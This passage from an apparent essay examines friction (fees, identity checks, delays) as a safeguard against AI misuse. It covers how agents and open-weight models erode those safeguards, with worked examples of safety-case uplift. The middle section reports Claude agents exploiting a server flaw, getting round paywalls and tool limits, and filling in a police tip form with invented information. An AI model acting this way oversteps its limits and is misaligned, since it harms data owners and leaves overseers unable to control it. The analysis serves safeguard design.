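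Using the open model costs money. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a laptop, so its users must rent powerful computers or pay a hosting company that might keep records. But many attackers can afford this. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI systems within a year.

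Developers of open-weight models can also add some friction. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. A skilled user might train the ability back in, but that takes more work than asking the model for an attack. Overall scores like Raschka's could therefore make an open model look closer to the frontier in a dangerous field than it is.

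Substitutes also complicate the safety case, whose uplift figure compares releasing a company's model with not releasing it. In the example above, suppose an unguarded open-weight model raises the success rate without the company's AI from 0.41 to 5.6 per 100 attempts. The company's guarded model then adds no uplift, because attackers would choose the open one. The company can correctly report this even though attempts succeed almost 14 times as often as before the open model appeared.

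Some people would rather pay for the better model than settle for the free one. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but others sell access to it there. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building with about 30 tenants, six of which were in this business, according to one occupant. Most of their customers may only want help with programming. But an identity check deters people by linking an account to the person who uses it, and a reseller breaks that link.

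### When the agent does the work

Most friction depends on a person feeling it. Mowshowitz gives the example of shops that handle refunds generously because asking for one is annoying, so anyone who bothers probably has a real complaint. If an AI agent writes the complaint and waits on hold, the same procedure no longer separates honest customers from people who ask for a refund on everything.

The same problem affects safeguards on AI systems. A company could require users to explain in writing why they need a sensitive answer, but another model can write the explanation in seconds. An engineer who has to type a deletion command could ask a second agent to type it. Then nobody has to look at the name of the database, and the company's records still list the command under the engineer's account.

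Using agents to evade safeguards also weakens the measurement in the safety case, which counts the hours people spend on evasion. Suppose agents reduce the four days of evasion in the invented example to one day of the attacker's own time. Someone with 30 days now gets as far as an unobstructed user would in 15. If the chances of success at 15, 45 and 150 unobstructed days are 1, 4 and 12 percent, successes rise from 0.98 to 3 per 100 attempts, and uplift is about four and a half times as high. Defeating the safeguards takes less of the attacker's time, even though the safeguards themselves are no weaker. A company that wants a realistic estimate should give its red team the best agents that attackers can get.

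Agents can also get around a restriction when nobody has asked them to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four types of unintended behaviour by Claude on real websites and servers:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, a digital key that identifies permitted users.
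- It got around the limits of the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude filled in one of the forms, which was for tips to the Philadelphia police, with invented information.

The fee is the clearest case of friction that failed. When an agency charges for its data, a person who wants the data has to decide whether it is worth the price. An agent may have no way to pay and no reason to care about the agency's income, so it treats the payment page as another technical obstacle. Its user may never learn about the fee, so nobody weighs f against v as the threshold model assumes.

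Two weeks later, Curi and Isenstadt (2026) reported a similar case in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*. Anthropic confirmed that Claude had accessed Georgia's total voter counts without human authorisation. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude had not entered the voter registration system or changed any records, and that the company had since taken steps to block such actions.

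Georgia officials disputed the story. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) reports that the secretary of state's office said the information was available free on a public website. If so, the fee protected very little, because it added no effective friction for anyone who knew about that site. If Claude did go around a payment page, that would still be worrying, because it might do the same where the restriction matters.

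Anthropic says the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier. The report describes four types of behaviour, but readers can't calculate how often Claude does such things because, as Rijo points out, Anthropic did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected.

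Anthropic found most of the cases in a review that began in July 2026 with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other work where Claude could reach the internet. It then switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such actions. According to Rijo, the company says the tools blocked every case in the report. That test was necessary but easy, since Anthropic already knew about those cases. Switching off the internet is a ban, which is much easier for a company to impose on its own tests than on a product whose users need the web.

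A fee therefore needs the same kind of outside enforcement as the database interlock. The state agency's server could refuse to release data until it receives payment, and the agent's own software could stop at any payment page and notify the user. An instruction to respect fees is weaker, because the agent may mistake a fee for a fault in the website and fail to apply the instruction.

### Costs that an agent can't absorb

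If extra effort is easy for an agent, friction has to require something the agent can't supply in unlimited amounts. The main candidates are money, identity, physical presence and waiting time.

Charging money is the simplest kind of friction. In the earlier example, an advertiser needed 999 extra email accounts to send 100,000 messages in one day. An agent might open them all in an afternoon, but if each account requires a $5 payment, they cost $4,995 however fast the agent works. But a fee does little to stop someone planning one serious attack, and the same is true of the higher price that Greenblatt proposed for dangerous biology. A thief can also pay with a stolen card.

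Identity checks are more promising against a determined actor. An agent that can fill in a thousand applications still can't produce a thousand real people for the police to hold accountable. Attackers will try forged documents and borrowed accounts, and the resellers in Beijing show that a market for such accounts can develop. Companies can make resale riskier by watching for accounts that seem to be used by many different people, but this requires collecting more information about honest users too.

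Physical presence is the hardest requirement to automate. An agent can book an appointment at a bank, but a person has to attend it. An attacker can hire a stand-in, but has to pay for every visit, and the stand-in may be able to tell the police what the attacker's instructions were. Requiring physical presence also places a heavy burden on some legitimate users, as the closures of American disability offices showed. An in-person check might suit a laboratory that wants access to the most sensitive biology tools, but would hardly suit a programmer who wants to test a website.

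Waiting time can't be shortened by working faster. But an agent can wait for a hundred things at once without getting bored, and someone with a plan can start the clock early. Against such a person, a delay works only if somebody uses it to look for trouble. With a detection rate of λ, the chance that someone notices a pending action within time t is

1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose staff at a software company notice suspicious deletions once every 12 hours on average. A one-hour delay gives them an 8 percent chance of stopping a deletion, while a 24-hour delay gives them an 86 percent chance.

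| Cost | What an AI agent can do about it | What still limits misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, such as forms, puzzles and typing | Do nearly all of it | Very little, unless a person has to do it |
| Money | Look for a way around the fee | The total price of many actions |
| Identity | Fill in the application | The number of real people willing to be traced |
| Physical presence | Book the appointment and hire a stand-in | Wages, travel and witnesses |
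| Waiting time | Start many waits at once | Somebody who uses the delay to check |

People who run a capable open-weight model on their own computers have to pay for hardware and electricity, but they don't have to prove their identity or wait for approval. The remaining friction comes from what they still need from others, such as laboratory materials, a bank account for stolen money, or entry to a building.
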